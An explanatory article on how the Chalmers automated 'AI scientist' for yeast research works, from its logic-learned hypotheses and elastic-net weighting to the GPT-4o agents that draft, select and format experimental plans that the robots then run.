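# How the Chalmers AI scientist's closed discovery loop works

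## What did the Chalmers researchers build?

The Chalmers AI scientist is an automated research system at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. It works on baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Software derives hypotheses about the yeast from public databases, a language model turns them into experimental plans, robots do most of the laboratory work, and statistical scripts compare the results with the predictions. The findings so far are small biochemical results, such as the finding that the amino acid arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast cells.

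The university announced the system on 30 September 2026. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, called it a "closed-loop AI laboratory". A closed loop is a research cycle in which the results of one experiment help choose the next without a person redesigning it. The published work contains one example, in which one of the nine hypotheses the researchers examined came from the system's own earlier measurements.

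*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the full account in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface, says that "the workflow is not fully automated". People still mixed stock solutions, carried some plates between machines, moved files and checked each plan for safety. Some press coverage overstated the automation. The headline of *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), published by the Swedish trade outlet Evertiq on 1 October, means that the robot can do research entirely by itself. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026), published a day later, was more accurate in describing "minimal human input".

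### The team and the dates

The paper has seven authors. Daniel Brunnsåker, Alexander Gower and Filip Kronström are computer scientists at Chalmers. Prajakta Naval, Erik Bjurström and Ievgeniia Tiukova work in its life sciences department, and Tiukova is also at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The senior author, Ross King, holds posts at Chalmers and the University of Cambridge, and earlier built two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Eve is the automated laboratory cell that grows the yeast in the new work. Funding came from the Swedish research programme WASP, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the Chalmers AI Research Centre and the Swedish research council Formas.

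The work predates the university's article, with a first preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, appearing in June 2025. By the end of October, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2025) had revised it and retitled it *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge*, putting the language-model agents first. The project is also the last of five studies in Brunnsåker's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*. Brunnsåker wrote most of the project's code and performed the experiments. The journal received the manuscript on 12 January 2026 and accepted it on 15 May. The typeset paper is dated 26 June, three months before the university's article.

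The team downloaded its yeast data in December 2024, and the system's language model is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. The design reported in the news in October 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

### Why yeast?

Yeast is a single-celled eukaryote, meaning that its cells have a nucleus, as plant and animal cells do. It also shares core metabolic pathways and the control of cell division with plants and animals. It is cheap, tough and quick to grow. In 1996 it became the first eukaryote with a fully sequenced genome, and geneticists then built large collections of deletion strains, each missing one gene. If a strain grows badly in salt, the missing gene is probably involved in tolerating salt.

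Decades of such experiments have filled public databases with records in a consistent format that a computer can search directly. This is perhaps the main reason the researchers chose yeast, but Brunnsåker expects the same methods to give weaker results in organisms with less extensive records. There is still plenty to discover in yeast, where roughly 20 percent of proteins remain poorly characterized, according to the abstract of an earlier thesis from the project, *Machine Learning Enabled Functional Discovery in Yeast Systems Biology*.

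The usual argument for automation starts from the number of possible experiments. Yeast has about 6,000 genes. Testing them one at a time is manageable, but genes act together, and a single deletion can mislead. Brunnsåker gives the example of yeast growing on the sugar galactose. Deleting the gene GAL3 cripples growth. Deleting GAL80 does little or nothing. Deleting both restores growth, which nobody could have read off the two single deletions. To look for every case of this kind, a laboratory would have to test each pair:

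6,000 × 5,999 / 2 ≈ 18 million pairs.

Nobody could test that many pairs by hand, but a large automated screen could. *Analysing the yeast complexome* describes a network for which geneticists had already measured growth in most of those 18 million pairs, finding about 350,000 positive and 550,000 negative interactions. A commentary on the same effort, *mSphere of Influence*, gives a count of about 23 million pairs, probably because the laboratories screened some of them more than once.

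The figure of 18 million is stronger evidence that biologists need robots than that they need a machine to choose the questions. The case for choosing gets stronger as experiments involve more variables. There are about 36 billion sets of three genes. With a choice of chemicals, several doses of each and measurements over time as well, no laboratory can run every experiment, however many robots it owns, so a person or a machine has to choose which ones to run.

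### What one experiment looks like

The Chalmers experiments did not delete any genes. The deletion strains supplied the data behind the hypotheses, while the robots grew a single reference strain throughout and varied what was in the growth medium. (The reference strain does lack one gene, HO, but the loss has no effect that matters here.)

The experiments vary two kinds of ingredient, stressors and supplements. A stressor is a chemical or condition that slows yeast growth, such as caffeine, formic acid or a very high concentration of sugar. A supplement is a compound, usually an amino acid, added to the medium to test a hypothesis. Every experiment checks whether the supplement changes the yeast's resistance, which is how well it grows despite the stressor.

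A typical hypothesis links resistance to the amount of some metabolite inside the cells. Metabolites are the small molecules that a cell makes or uses, such as amino acids. Adding an amino acid to the medium may not raise its level inside the cell, since the cell may convert it into something else. The team therefore needs to measure both growth and metabolite levels in each experiment. It measures the metabolites through metabolomics, which covers many of them at once, using a mass spectrometer. This instrument turns molecules into charged particles and sorts them by mass and charge. Brunnsåker describes metabolite levels as the data closest to a cell's observable state, and as highly volatile.

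A large language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and can write text in response to instructions. In this system, an agent is a language model with one job in the workflow and its own instructions. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary with defined relations between its terms. In the yeast community's ontology of traits, for example, resistance to osmotic stress and resistance to chemicals are both grouped under stress resistance. A separate ontology gives every chemical a standard identifier. Using both, a program can match records from two laboratories that concern the same trait and the same compound.

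### One turn of the loop

The hypothesis about arginine and caffeine is a convenient example of how the system works. The process Brunnsåker and colleagues describe can be summarized in seven steps.

1. Software assembles a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, traits and metabolism, all in one logical format. People chose the sources, and kept only traits that their laboratory could do something about. A fact might record that the strain without a particular gene resists caffeine unusually well.

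2. A logic learner searches the facts for descriptions that many deletion strains share. Its method is inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds readable logical rules in a database of facts. It produced 735 rules, and one of them simply picks out the strains with increased resistance to caffeine.

3. A regression, which is a statistical fit, compares the rules with an older set of measurements of amino acids in 4,678 deletion strains. It links the caffeine rule to low arginine. That link is the hypothesis: cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. The regression yielded 1,933 such hypotheses across 16 amino acids, each with a weight for the strength of the link.

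4. GPT-4o designs the experiment, in three separate roles. One agent explains the hypothesis and drafts a plan, a second picks the best of several drafts, and a third rewrites the chosen plan as a structured file that the laboratory software can read. Before that last stage a person reviews the plan for safety. In the caffeine case the plan tests the hypothesis backwards, because the experiment adds a nutrient where the hypothesis speaks of having less of it. If low arginine protects against caffeine, extra arginine should make caffeine worse.

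5. Robots run the experiment. Scripts work out which well of the plate gets which mixture, a liquid-handling robot dispenses the compounds, and Eve grows the yeast for 20 hours. Some wells get a negative control, a different amino acid that should have no effect. Here it was alanine.

6. Instruments take the measurements. A plate reader follows growth by how cloudy each well becomes. At the end, robots stop the cells' metabolism with very cold methanol and extract the metabolites, and the mass spectrometer measures them.

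7. A statistics script gives the verdict, and other software files it. The script asks whether arginine and caffeine together cut growth by more than their separate effects would explain, and whether alanine did the same. Arginine had the predicted effect, and alanine a weaker one. The hypothesis, the plan, every reply from the language model and the results all go into a graph database, a store of facts as linked items.

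The loop can return from step 7 to the beginning in two ways, and the researchers showed each once. If a new hypothesis concerns a combination that the robots have already tested, a query to the graph database can replace an experiment. A further regression, on the system's own measurements, can also suggest a metabolite that nobody had asked about. This led to the finding that aminoadipate, a compound related to the amino acid lysine, partly protects yeast against formic acid. In his thesis, Brunnsåker acknowledges that feedback from results "is still underutilised", since the system does not explicitly update its own models.

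### What the language model did and did not do

The logic learner and the regression (steps 2 and 3) produced all the first-round hypotheses, and another regression produced the formic acid follow-up. Wik names large language models first among the advances behind the system, but GPT-4o, the language model, generated none of these hypotheses. It received each one and worked out how to test it.

The researchers' early descriptions make this division clear. The title of a conference poster by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, assigns the guiding to relational learning, of which inductive logic programming is one kind, and the experimental design to the language model. In the abstract of the first preprint, language models likewise "automate parts of experimental design". Later wording is looser.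 In the thesis's chapter on limitations, Brunnsåker writes of using language models for "hypothesis generation and planning", although the detailed descriptions elsewhere in the thesis assign the hypotheses to the logic learner. The agents did suggest possible biological mechanisms for the hypotheses they received, probably from what GPT-4o had learned in training, but Brunnsåker and colleagues say that they made little use of these suggestions.

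The hypotheses the system can generate depend on the databases, the form of rule the logic learner may look for, and the amino acid measurements. Replacing GPT-4o with a better language model from 2026 might therefore improve the plans, but it would not change the list of 1,933 hypotheses.

The system used one language model, GPT-4o, with three sets of instructions, although some news reports mention several models and the paper's phrase "multi-agent framework" can suggest a team of different AIs. The diagram in Brunnsåker's thesis shows only two agents, one that plans and one that formats the plan. The journal paper adds a third, which chooses between drafts. GPT-4o also wrote those drafts. Having it choose among them may well catch careless errors, but a mistake about yeast that shaped the drafts is likely to shape the choice as well.

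## How does the system turn yeast databases into testable hypotheses?

The hypotheses come from two sets of records about yeast deletion strains. One covers how the strains behave, such as which grow badly in lithium, and the other covers how much of each amino acid they contain. The logic learner groups the strains by behavior, and the regression links those groups to amino acid levels. If lithium-sensitive strains tend to be short of arginine, the hypothesis is that extra arginine will help yeast tolerate lithium.

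### The fact base

The records of behaviour are part of a database of about 60,000 facts, which Brunnsåker and colleagues assembled from four public sources. The Saccharomyces Genome Database collects findings on yeast genes, including what happens to a strain when a gene is missing. ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) is an ontology that identifies the chemicals and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a program can classify spermine as an organic amino compound. STITCH lists interactions between proteins and chemicals. Yeast9 is a model of all of yeast metabolism that links each reaction to the genes for the enzymes that carry it out. Researchers normally use such models to simulate growth, but here Yeast9 only supplies facts about which genes act on which metabolites.

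All the facts are in Datalog, a simple logical language for databases. A Datalog fact consists of the name of a relation and the things that it relates. In simplified notation, an invented fact might look like this:

`phenotype(strain 17, decreased resistance, lithium)`

A rule has a head, an arrow and one or more conditions. A capital letter stands for anything that meets the conditions:

`cells(A) ← phenotype(A, decreased resistance, lithium)`

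This rule picks out every strain with decreased resistance to lithium. Rules can also follow a chain of facts from one source to another. An example from Brunnsåker, in the style of his earlier study of yeast proteins, picks out genes that code for an enzyme acting on glutamine and whose regulator is a protein located in the mitochondrion. An ordinary table with one row per gene has no natural column for the location of a gene's regulator, but a logical database can represent it easily.

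In one of two filtering steps, the researchers kept only facts about traits that their laboratory could work with, such as resistance to chemicals, accumulation of compounds and sensitivity to environmental conditions. The paper's second author, Gower, explains in the doctoral thesis *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (2026) that the team began its design with the laboratory hardware because it was the least flexible part. The experiments that the robots could run determined the form of the hypotheses, so the learner could look only for rules that fitted those experiments. With different equipment, the team could allow different forms.

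Second, they kept only facts from systematic sets of mutants. This filter probably matters more than it seems to, because Datalog treats anything missing from the database as false. If a strain has no record of lithium sensitivity, every rule treats it as not sensitive, even if nobody ever tested it. A systematic screen tests nearly every strain in a collection, so a missing record usually means that the strain behaved normally, whereas in studies of single genes it would often mean that nobody had tested the strain.

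### What counts as a good rule?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) starts from background knowledge, B, and a set of examples, E, and searches for a logic program, h, that together with B accounts for the examples. In the textbook case, h should cover the positive examples, E⁺, but not the negative examples, E⁻. Brunnsåker, following the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, lists four conditions that a correct h should meet. In the notation below, ∧ means "and", ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply" and ⊥ is a contradiction.

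- Necessity: B ⊭ E⁺. The background alone does not already imply the positive examples. If it did, h would be redundant.
- Sufficiency: B ∧ h ⊨ E⁺. The background and h together imply all the positive examples.
- Weak consistency: B ∧ h ⊭ ⊥. The background and h do not contradict each other.
- Strong consistency: B ∧ h ∧ E⁻ ⊭ ⊥. They still do not after the negative examples are added, so h does not wrongly cover any of them.

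Suppose the positive examples are three salt-tolerant strains, each missing one gene, and the background knowledge records which cellular process each missing gene belongs to. A candidate rule might be that a strain tolerates salt if its missing gene belongs to process P. The rule is sufficient if all three missing genes belong to P, and strongly consistent if no salt-sensitive strain lacks a gene from P.

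Biological data rarely satisfy both sufficiency and strong consistency, since a single mistaken record can violate either. People who apply ILP to noisy data therefore often replace these two conditions with statistical criteria. Brunnsåker describes relaxing sufficiency, generally requiring only weak consistency, and treating necessity as a secondary safeguard.

The Chalmers system's use of ILP is closer to data mining than to explanation. Its positive examples are the deleted genes, and there is no single trait, such as salt tolerance, for a rule to explain. A rule that covered every strain would be useless, so the learner keeps any description that fits enough of the strains. ILP researchers call h a hypothesis, but in this system it is only part of one, because it describes a group of strains and makes no prediction until the regression links that group to an amino acid.

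### How does the search work?

The learner is Aleph, an established ILP program, running a simplified version of the WARMR algorithm, which looks for patterns that occur often. In 1999, Luc Dehaspe and Hannu Toivonen published work on finding frequent Datalog patterns, and Ross King, the senior author of the Chalmers paper, co-wrote a 2001 paper on using WARMR for chemical data. WARMR needs a limit on what a pattern may look like, a place to start and a way to avoid checking every combination.

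The language bias limits the rules by listing the relations they may contain and how those relations may fit together. One entry in Brunnsåker's protein study was `regulates(+Gene, -Gene, #Type)`. The plus sign marks a gene already in the rule, the minus sign introduces a new gene, and the hash sign requires a fixed value, here the type of regulation. For the AI scientist, the team steered the search towards rules that include a trait, a compound and sometimes a condition such as a dose, which is roughly what one growth experiment covers.

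The system starts from a bottom clause, the most specific rule that covers a given example. For one deletion strain, this is a long rule combining everything in the database about that strain that the language bias allows. A made-up bottom clause might describe cells with decreased resistance to lithium *and* increased resistance to caffeine *and* decreased resistance to formic acid. Dropping conditions gives shorter rules that still cover the strain.

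ILP programs can derive a bottom clause by inverse entailment, which is a rearrangement of the sufficiency condition (¬ means "not" and → means "if … then"):

B ∧ h ⊨ E⁺
is equivalent to B ⊨ (h → E⁺),
which is equivalent to B ⊨ (¬E⁺ → ¬h),
which is equivalent to B ∧ ¬E⁺ ⊨ ¬h.

The last line is useful because everything on its left is known. A program can work out everything that follows from the background and the negated example, then negate the result to get the most specific rule.

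Brunnsåker and colleagues built the bottom clause from the 25 genes with the most recorded phenotypes (observable traits). This makes the search manageable but also biases it. If every rule generalizes from what the database holds on these 25 genes, a stressor that affects none of the 25 strains cannot appear in any rule, however many other strains it affects. Because the facts come from systematic screens, the genes with the most records are probably those whose loss disturbs many traits at once. That makes them a good source of conditions to search over, but less useful for finding a specialized gene with one unusual response.

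From this starting point, WARMR adds one condition at each level and counts the strains that still fit. One branch of the search might go as follows, with invented counts.

| Level | Description | Strains covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cells with decreased resistance to some chemical | 900 |
| 2 | … where the chemical is lithium | 120 |
| 3 | … and the treatment is 0.1 M lithium chloride | 60 |

If a description covers fewer strains than a preset threshold, WARMR discards it and never extends it. This does not miss any description that meets the threshold, because adding a condition can only reduce the number of strains covered or leave it unchanged. For example, if only five strains are sensitive to a compound, any description that includes that sensitivity can cover at most five. With 1,000 possible conditions, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, and pruning removes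 most of them before the program has to count the strains they cover.

The search produced 735 distinct rules. Many covered exactly the same strains as another rule, at least among the strains with amino acid measurements. The researchers used a scored vocabulary to keep the most detailed version of each, which left 390 rules. For example, suppose every record of lithium sensitivity came from a test at 0.1 M. The rules "sensitive to lithium" and "sensitive to 0.1 M lithium chloride" would then cover the same strains, and no statistical method could tell them apart. It makes sense to keep the second rule because it suggests a dose for the experiment.

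The rules that led to experiments are much simpler than this machinery allows. Those that Brunnsåker and colleagues print contain only a trait, a compound and sometimes a condition, and none uses a protein interaction from STITCH or a reaction from Yeast9. Each in effect looks up the strains that resist a certain chemical unusually well or badly, and an ordinary database query could list such groups without ILP. The case for ILP is stronger for rules that combine several relations, like the one about glutamine enzymes and mitochondrial regulators. The researchers call the hypotheses they tested "simple" and say the framework could handle other types. Brunnsåker also warns that people have to curate and prune an ILP search heavily to keep it tractable, which risks excluding relevant but complex patterns.

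### How does a rule get its weight?

To turn a group of strains into a prediction, the researchers needed a measurement that they could also make in their own laboratory. They used amino acid measurements that Mülleder and colleagues made across the yeast deletion collection and published in *Functional metabolomics describes the yeast biosynthetic regulome* (2016). According to the thesis, the aim was to use regression "to force a testable implication unto the logic programs".

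The system first converts the rules into a table, a step logicians call propositionalization. The table has a row for each of the 4,678 deletion strains and a column for each rule. A cell contains 1 if the rule covers the strain and 0 if it does not. The regression receives only these ones and zeros, not the logical structure of the rules, but a person can still read the result directly because each column stands for a known rule. Brunnsåker argues that interpretation therefore depends much less on the statistical model, since its inputs already have meaning.

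The regression is an elastic net, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large or numerous coefficients. For one amino acid, let yᵢ be its level in strain i, let xᵢⱼ be 1 or 0 depending on whether rule j covers strain i, and let n be the number of strains. In its standard form, the elastic net chooses the baseline β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²].

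The first part measures how badly the model fits the data. The second is a penalty with overall strength λ, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two terms. The absolute-value term, |βⱼ|, pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the list of rules. The squared term, βⱼ², tends to spread the weight over rules that cover nearly the same strains. An ordinary regression might instead give one of those rules a huge positive coefficient and another a huge negative one.

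The researchers fitted each model by tenfold cross-validation, dividing the strains into ten parts and fitting the model ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They averaged each coefficient over the ten fits and removed a rule from an amino acid's list if the average was zero. This filter is lenient because, unless positive and negative values cancel, it removes a rule only if all ten coefficients are zero. A rule with a nonzero coefficient in just one fit still counts as a hypothesis.

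The parts left out also show whether the model can predict strains that it has not seen. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse. The researchers dropped every amino acid with a negative cross-validated R². This removed the cases in which the rules didn't help at all, but even a model that explained 1 percent of the variation would pass.

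Sixteen of the standard 20 amino acids remained. The thesis's chart of them omits cysteine, glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan. The 390 rules and 16 amino acids formed 6,240 possible pairs, of which 1,933 (31 percent) had a non-zero coefficient, an average of about five amino acids per rule.

Brunnsåker and colleagues call the 1,933 hypotheses "independent", which is true only in that the laboratory could test each one separately. One rule about caffeine resistance may lead to hypotheses about arginine, lysine and several other amino acids, all based on the same strains. If those strains share a general metabolic disturbance, all of these hypotheses may reflect it, so 1,933 is better understood as the number of hypotheses available to test than as the number of discoveries to expect.

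The weights rank the hypotheses for testing. The researchers rescaled the coefficients so that the largest has a size of 1. They probably did this for each amino acid separately, in which case a weight of 1 marks the strongest rule for that amino acid but doesn't measure how well the rules predict it overall. According to the paper, the system selected the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid. But the first seven experiments cover only five amino acids, with arginine and glutamate appearing twice. Unless there were ties, at least two of the seven hypotheses must have come from lower down the list, and these experiments tested none for the other 11 amino acids.

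### From the lithium rule to a prediction

One of the tested rules concerns lithium. In simplified notation it is

`−arginine, cells(A) ← phenotype(A, decreased resistance, B, C), compound(B, lithium), condition(C, 0.1 M lithium chloride)`

The part from `cells(A)` onwards came from the logic learner. It describes strains, A, that have decreased resistance to a compound, B, under a condition, C, where B is lithium and C is treatment with 0.1 M lithium chloride. The minus sign and the word "arginine" came from the regression. The whole line means that strains with decreased resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine than other strains.

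A small table of six invented strains, with invented values, shows where such a coefficient comes from. An arginine level of 1.0 is typical.

| Strain | Does the lithium rule cover it? | Arginine level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (yes) | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 (yes) | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 (yes) | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 (no) | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 (no) | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 (no) | 1.1 |

The covered strains average 0.8 and the others average 1.0. With a single yes/no column and no penalty, the coefficient is the difference between the two averages, 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The penalty pulls it towards zero. With λ = 0.04 and α = 0.5, the formula above gives about −0.11. With λ = 0.1 and the same α, it gives exactly zero, which would remove the rule from arginine's list.

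The real model uses 390 columns together to explain the same measurements, so the coefficient for lithium is roughly the difference between averages that remains after accounting for the other rules that cover the same strains. A strain that is sensitive to lithium, caffeine and formic acid contributes to several coefficients.

The last step is to predict what will happen when the laboratory adds the amino acid. The prediction depends on whether the rule describes increased or decreased resistance and whether the coefficient is positive or negative. The tested hypotheses include all four combinations.

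| Strains that the rule covers | What the regression found | Prediction if the laboratory adds the amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| Increased resistance to caffeine | Less arginine | Arginine lowers resistance |
| Decreased resistance to spermine | More glutamate | Glutamate lowers resistance |
| Decreased resistance to lithium | Less arginine | Arginine raises resistance |
| Increased resistance to lactic acid | More proline | Proline raises resistance |

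The system predicted that arginine would help yeast survive lithium and would make caffeine more harmful to yeast. The two predictions are compatible because the rules behind them cover different groups of strains. The lithium prediction failed in the laboratory.

### Does a correlation justify the experiment?

The regression compares thousands of deletion strains, whereas the experiment feeds a compound to the single reference strain, so the regression can predict the experiment's result only if many assumptions hold.

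The regression predicts amino acid levels from traits, but the hypothesis reverses the direction. Gower gives its general form as a change in the accumulation of an amino acid that leads to a phenotype. The reversal doesn't affect a correlation, which has no direction, but it matters a great deal for a causal claim. A shortage of arginine might make strains sensitive to lithium, but the missing gene might equally cause both the shortage and the sensitivity.

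Yeast stores much of its arginine in the vacuole, which also helps the cell deal with excess metal ions. Deleting a gene that the vacuole needs could therefore reduce the store of arginine and weaken the defence against lithium, even if arginine has no effect on lithium tolerance. Deleting a gene can also slow growth, which could alter amino acid levels and stress tolerance together. In his protein study, Brunnsåker found that abnormal growth rates strongly influenced the levels of many proteins, typically alongside abnormal levels of amino acids. The regression can account for slow growth only to the extent that some of its rules happen to pick out the slow-growing strains. Brunnsåker warns that a feature can predict an outcome reliably without being part of its cause.

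The system uses the correlation only to choose which experiments to run. The robots then add arginine to some wells and not to others, and all the wells contain the same strain, so differences between deletion strains cannot produce a false result. A bad correlation wastes a plate, but it does not by itself create a false discovery. This supports the system as a whole, but it does not show that the regression is a good guide to which experiments to run. Showing that would require the same tests on randomly chosen pairs of amino acids and stressors, which Brunnsåker and colleagues did not include. The closest thing in their study is the negative control, which the software picks from the amino acids with a zero coefficient for the rule in question.

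The causal claim itself has two links, which Brunnsåker and colleagues set out explicitly:

supplement in the medium → accumulation in the cell → change in resistance.

The first link may fail because the cell converts the compound, does not take it up, or makes less of its own when the medium contains some. In both glutamate experiments, for example, the researchers could not show that extra glutamate in the medium raised the amount inside the cells. The correlation does not test this link, because it concerns amounts inside deletion strains, which resulted from a missing gene rather than from a compound added to the medium.

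The correlation offers some evidence for the second link, but that evidence comes from different cells than the ones the system tested. In the lithium example, the strains behind the rule are sensitive to lithium and have less arginine than usual. If the shortage causes the sensitivity, giving those strains arginine should help them. The reference strain has no such shortage, so extra arginine might do nothing for it even if the causal explanation is true. Feeding arginine to the lithium-sensitive strains would have been a more direct test. The failed prediction therefore counts against the claim the system tested, that arginine helps ordinary yeast in lithium, but is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in the deletion strains.

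The hypotheses about arginine and caffeine, glutamine and acetic acid, and arginine and lithium all concern a *reduced* level of an amino acid, but the laboratory tested them by adding the amino acid. This extrapolation is valid only if the effect continues in a straight line from below the normal level to above it. Biology has many exceptions. For example, a cell may need a certain amount of a nutrient but gain nothing from more.

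The researchers acknowledge that this assumption of linearity may not hold in every biological context, but say it makes the results easier to interpret. The assumption also means that when two rules cover the same strain, the regression adds their coefficients, as though each trait went with its own fixed change in the amino acid regardless of the other. The effects of genes often do not combine so simply, as the case of GAL3 and GAL80 showed.

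Their other caveat is that accumulation, the amount of a metabolite in the cell at one moment, differs from flux, the rate at which material flows through a reaction. A cell may contain little arginine because it makes little, or because it makes plenty and uses it up at once. The amino acid survey would record a low level in both cases. But if the rapid use of arginine is what protects the cell, adding more might strengthen the protection, whereas the regression predicts that it would weaken it. Yeast9 cannot resolve this, because simulations with such models usually assume a steady state, in which each metabolite is produced as fast as it is consumed. This is written Sv = 0, where S is a matrix of the reactions and v is the list of fluxes. The equation constrains the fluxes but does not determine how much of each metabolite the cell contains.

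Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest measuring fluxes (reaction rates) directly, modelling how metabolism changes over time and dropping the assumption of linearity. There is some precedent for using fluxes in a 2019 study of antibiotic resistance by Jason Yang and colleagues, which Brunnsåker's thesis cites. Its linear model took reaction rates as inputs and gave explanations in terms of actual biochemistry. Brunnsåker's group cautions that hypotheses of this kind could be harder to interpret and communicate. By contrast, a language model can turn a crude statement such as "less arginine, more caffeine resistance" into a plan for a single plate of yeast.

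## What do the language models do, and how is their output checked?

To test a hypothesis such as "less arginine, more caffeine resistance", a robot also needs instructions on how much caffeine to use, how much arginine to add and what to compare the result with. GPT-4o supplies most of these details, working as three agents: a planner, a selector and a formatter.

### Drafting a plan

The planner receives the hypothesis and a standard context covering scientific background, the laboratory's protocols and its practical limits. It returns a detailed explanation of the hypothesis and a basic plan for testing it. The prompt templates are in the project's public GitHub repository, GenExp. An early version of the workflow, shown on a conference poster by Brunnsåker and colleagues, already gave the model "hardware and feasibility constraints" with each hypothesis.

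The prompt also affects what the arrow in a hypothesis means. Brunnsåker and colleagues read "A implies B" as a claim about interventions: bringing about state A leads to state B, and B does not follow without the intervention. Optionally, a different intervention, the negative control, does not lead to B either. This differs from ordinary logic, where "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, which is no use to an experimenter. Under the interventional reading, a plan for the caffeine hypothesis needs wells with extra arginine, wells without it and wells with the control amino acid. People had settled this basic structure before GPT-4o saw any hypothesis. They had also worked out how to split each hypothesis into its two causal links. The researchers suggest a language model might do this in future projects, but they have not tried it.

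The planner's main contribution is probably choosing the doses. The hypothesis already names the stressor and the amino acid, and sometimes the stressor's dose, as with 0.1 M lithium chloride. The strain, the usual growth medium and the 20 hours of growth stayed the same across experiments. The charts in Brunnsåker's thesis show how much the doses varied. In the caffeine experiment, the yeast received arginine at 0.1 and 5 millimolar (mM, thousandths of a mole per litre), a fiftyfold range. The glutamate doses were 5 and 10 mM with spermine, and 1 and 10 mM with formic acid.

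These choices can decide whether an experiment shows anything. If the stressor alone nearly stops growth, a supplement that worsens its effect can't reduce growth much further. A protective supplement will also make little difference if the stressor barely slows growth. A biologist unsure of the right dose would normally run a small pilot first. The published workflow has no pilot step, so the planner has to rely on the context and on what GPT-4o learned about yeast in training.

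A review of such tools, *AI for Biologists* (2026), lists the limits of language models used as plain chatbots. They are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, cannot identify the source of an answer, sometimes make fluent but false statements, and cannot run software. The Chalmers design addresses some of these limits. The context supplies facts about the laboratory that GPT-4o could not have learned in training, and ordinary scripts run the equipment. But the graph database can show only that the planner proposed a certain dose of caffeine, not where the number came from.

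### Choosing a draft and formatting it

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The system uses this to generate several versions of the explanation and plan from the same context. The selector then picks one based on its relevance to yeast physiology, its safety and its fidelity to the context.

None of these criteria covers how informative the experiment would be. Two drafts could be equally relevant, safe and faithful to the context even if one used a dose of caffeine too weak to have a meaningful effect. The selector might still detect the problem, since GPT-4o has some information about caffeine, but its stated criteria do not require this check.

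Once a person has approved the chosen plan as safe, the formatter rewrites it in JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a label. The example below uses the doses from the caffeine experiment, but its labels and layout are invented.

```
{
  "hypothesis": "less arginine -> more caffeine resistance",
  "stressor": {"compound": "caffeine", "doses_mM": [0, 5]},
  "supplement": {"compound": "L-arginine", "doses_mM": [0, 0.1, 5]},
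  "negative_control": {"compound": "L-alanine", "dose_mM": 5},
  "prediction": "arginine lowers caffeine resistance",
  "duration_hours": 20
}
```

A script can use a file like this to work out that the experiment needs eight kinds of well. Each of the four amino acid options (none, a little arginine, a lot of arginine, or alanine) is needed with and without caffeine.

The format also addresses one of the researchers' complaints about other language-model systems, which they say rely on "loosely typed message passing". An agent in such a system may send another a paragraph of prose without any software checking that the dose is a number or that the compound exists. The Chalmers planner and selector also work with prose, but the laboratory software receives only the structured file.

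### What can the automatic checks catch?

The system checks the JSON file against the original context and hypothesis. If the file fails any check, the formatter tries again, up to three times. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not list the checks in the article, but readers can work out which kinds of error they could catch.

| Error in the file | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format | A missing bracket | Any program that reads JSON |
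| Impossible instruction | A compound that the laboratory does not have | Comparison with the context |
| Wrong experiment | Lysine in place of arginine | Comparison with the hypothesis |
| Poor choice of dose | Too little caffeine to slow growth | Knowledge of yeast, or a pilot experiment |

Retrying works well against random errors. If one attempt in five failed, and the failures were independent, the original attempt and all three retries would fail in only one case in 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). Retrying helps much less when the plan is flawed, because the formatter starts from the same plan each time, and it doesn't help with errors that the checks miss. The safety review comes before this stage, so by design only the automatic checks can stop a formatting error from reaching the robots.

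Some undetected errors would do little harm, because the later scripts take their instructions from the file, including the doses they use in the statistics. If the formatter wrote 0.5 mM instead of 5 mM, the robot would dispense 0.5 mM and the scripts would use the same dose in the statistics, so the result would be a valid test of a different dose. A mistake about the direction of the prediction is more serious, because it could make a failed hypothesis look like a success.

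In his thesis, Brunnsåker warns that language models may invent entities, misread their context or propose experiments that are "syntactically correct but scientifically infeasible". The JSON format protects well against syntax errors but does little to prevent scientific ones. He also cites parts of this workflow as an example of the risk of letting opaque models make decisions without human oversight.

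### How does the system choose a negative control?

The usual growth medium contains ammonium, which gives the yeast nitrogen, but no amino acids, so any amino acid the robots add is an extra nutrient. If arginine changes how yeast copes with caffeine, the cause could be something specific to arginine or simply the extra nutrition. The negative control helps separate the two explanations.

The system picks the control from the amino acids whose regression coefficient is zero for the rule behind the hypothesis. In the caffeine case, the regression found no link between alanine and the caffeine-resistant strains. Of the 6,240 pairs of rules and amino acids, 4,307 have a zero coefficient, so the average rule leaves about 11 of the 16 amino acids available. A link found in just one of the ten fits normally rules an amino acid out.

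Brunnsåker and colleagues do not explain how the system chooses among the candidates. They report that it used alanine in five of the first seven experiments, which would be very unlikely if it chose at random. Perhaps it chose alanine because of the order of the list or what the laboratory had in stock.

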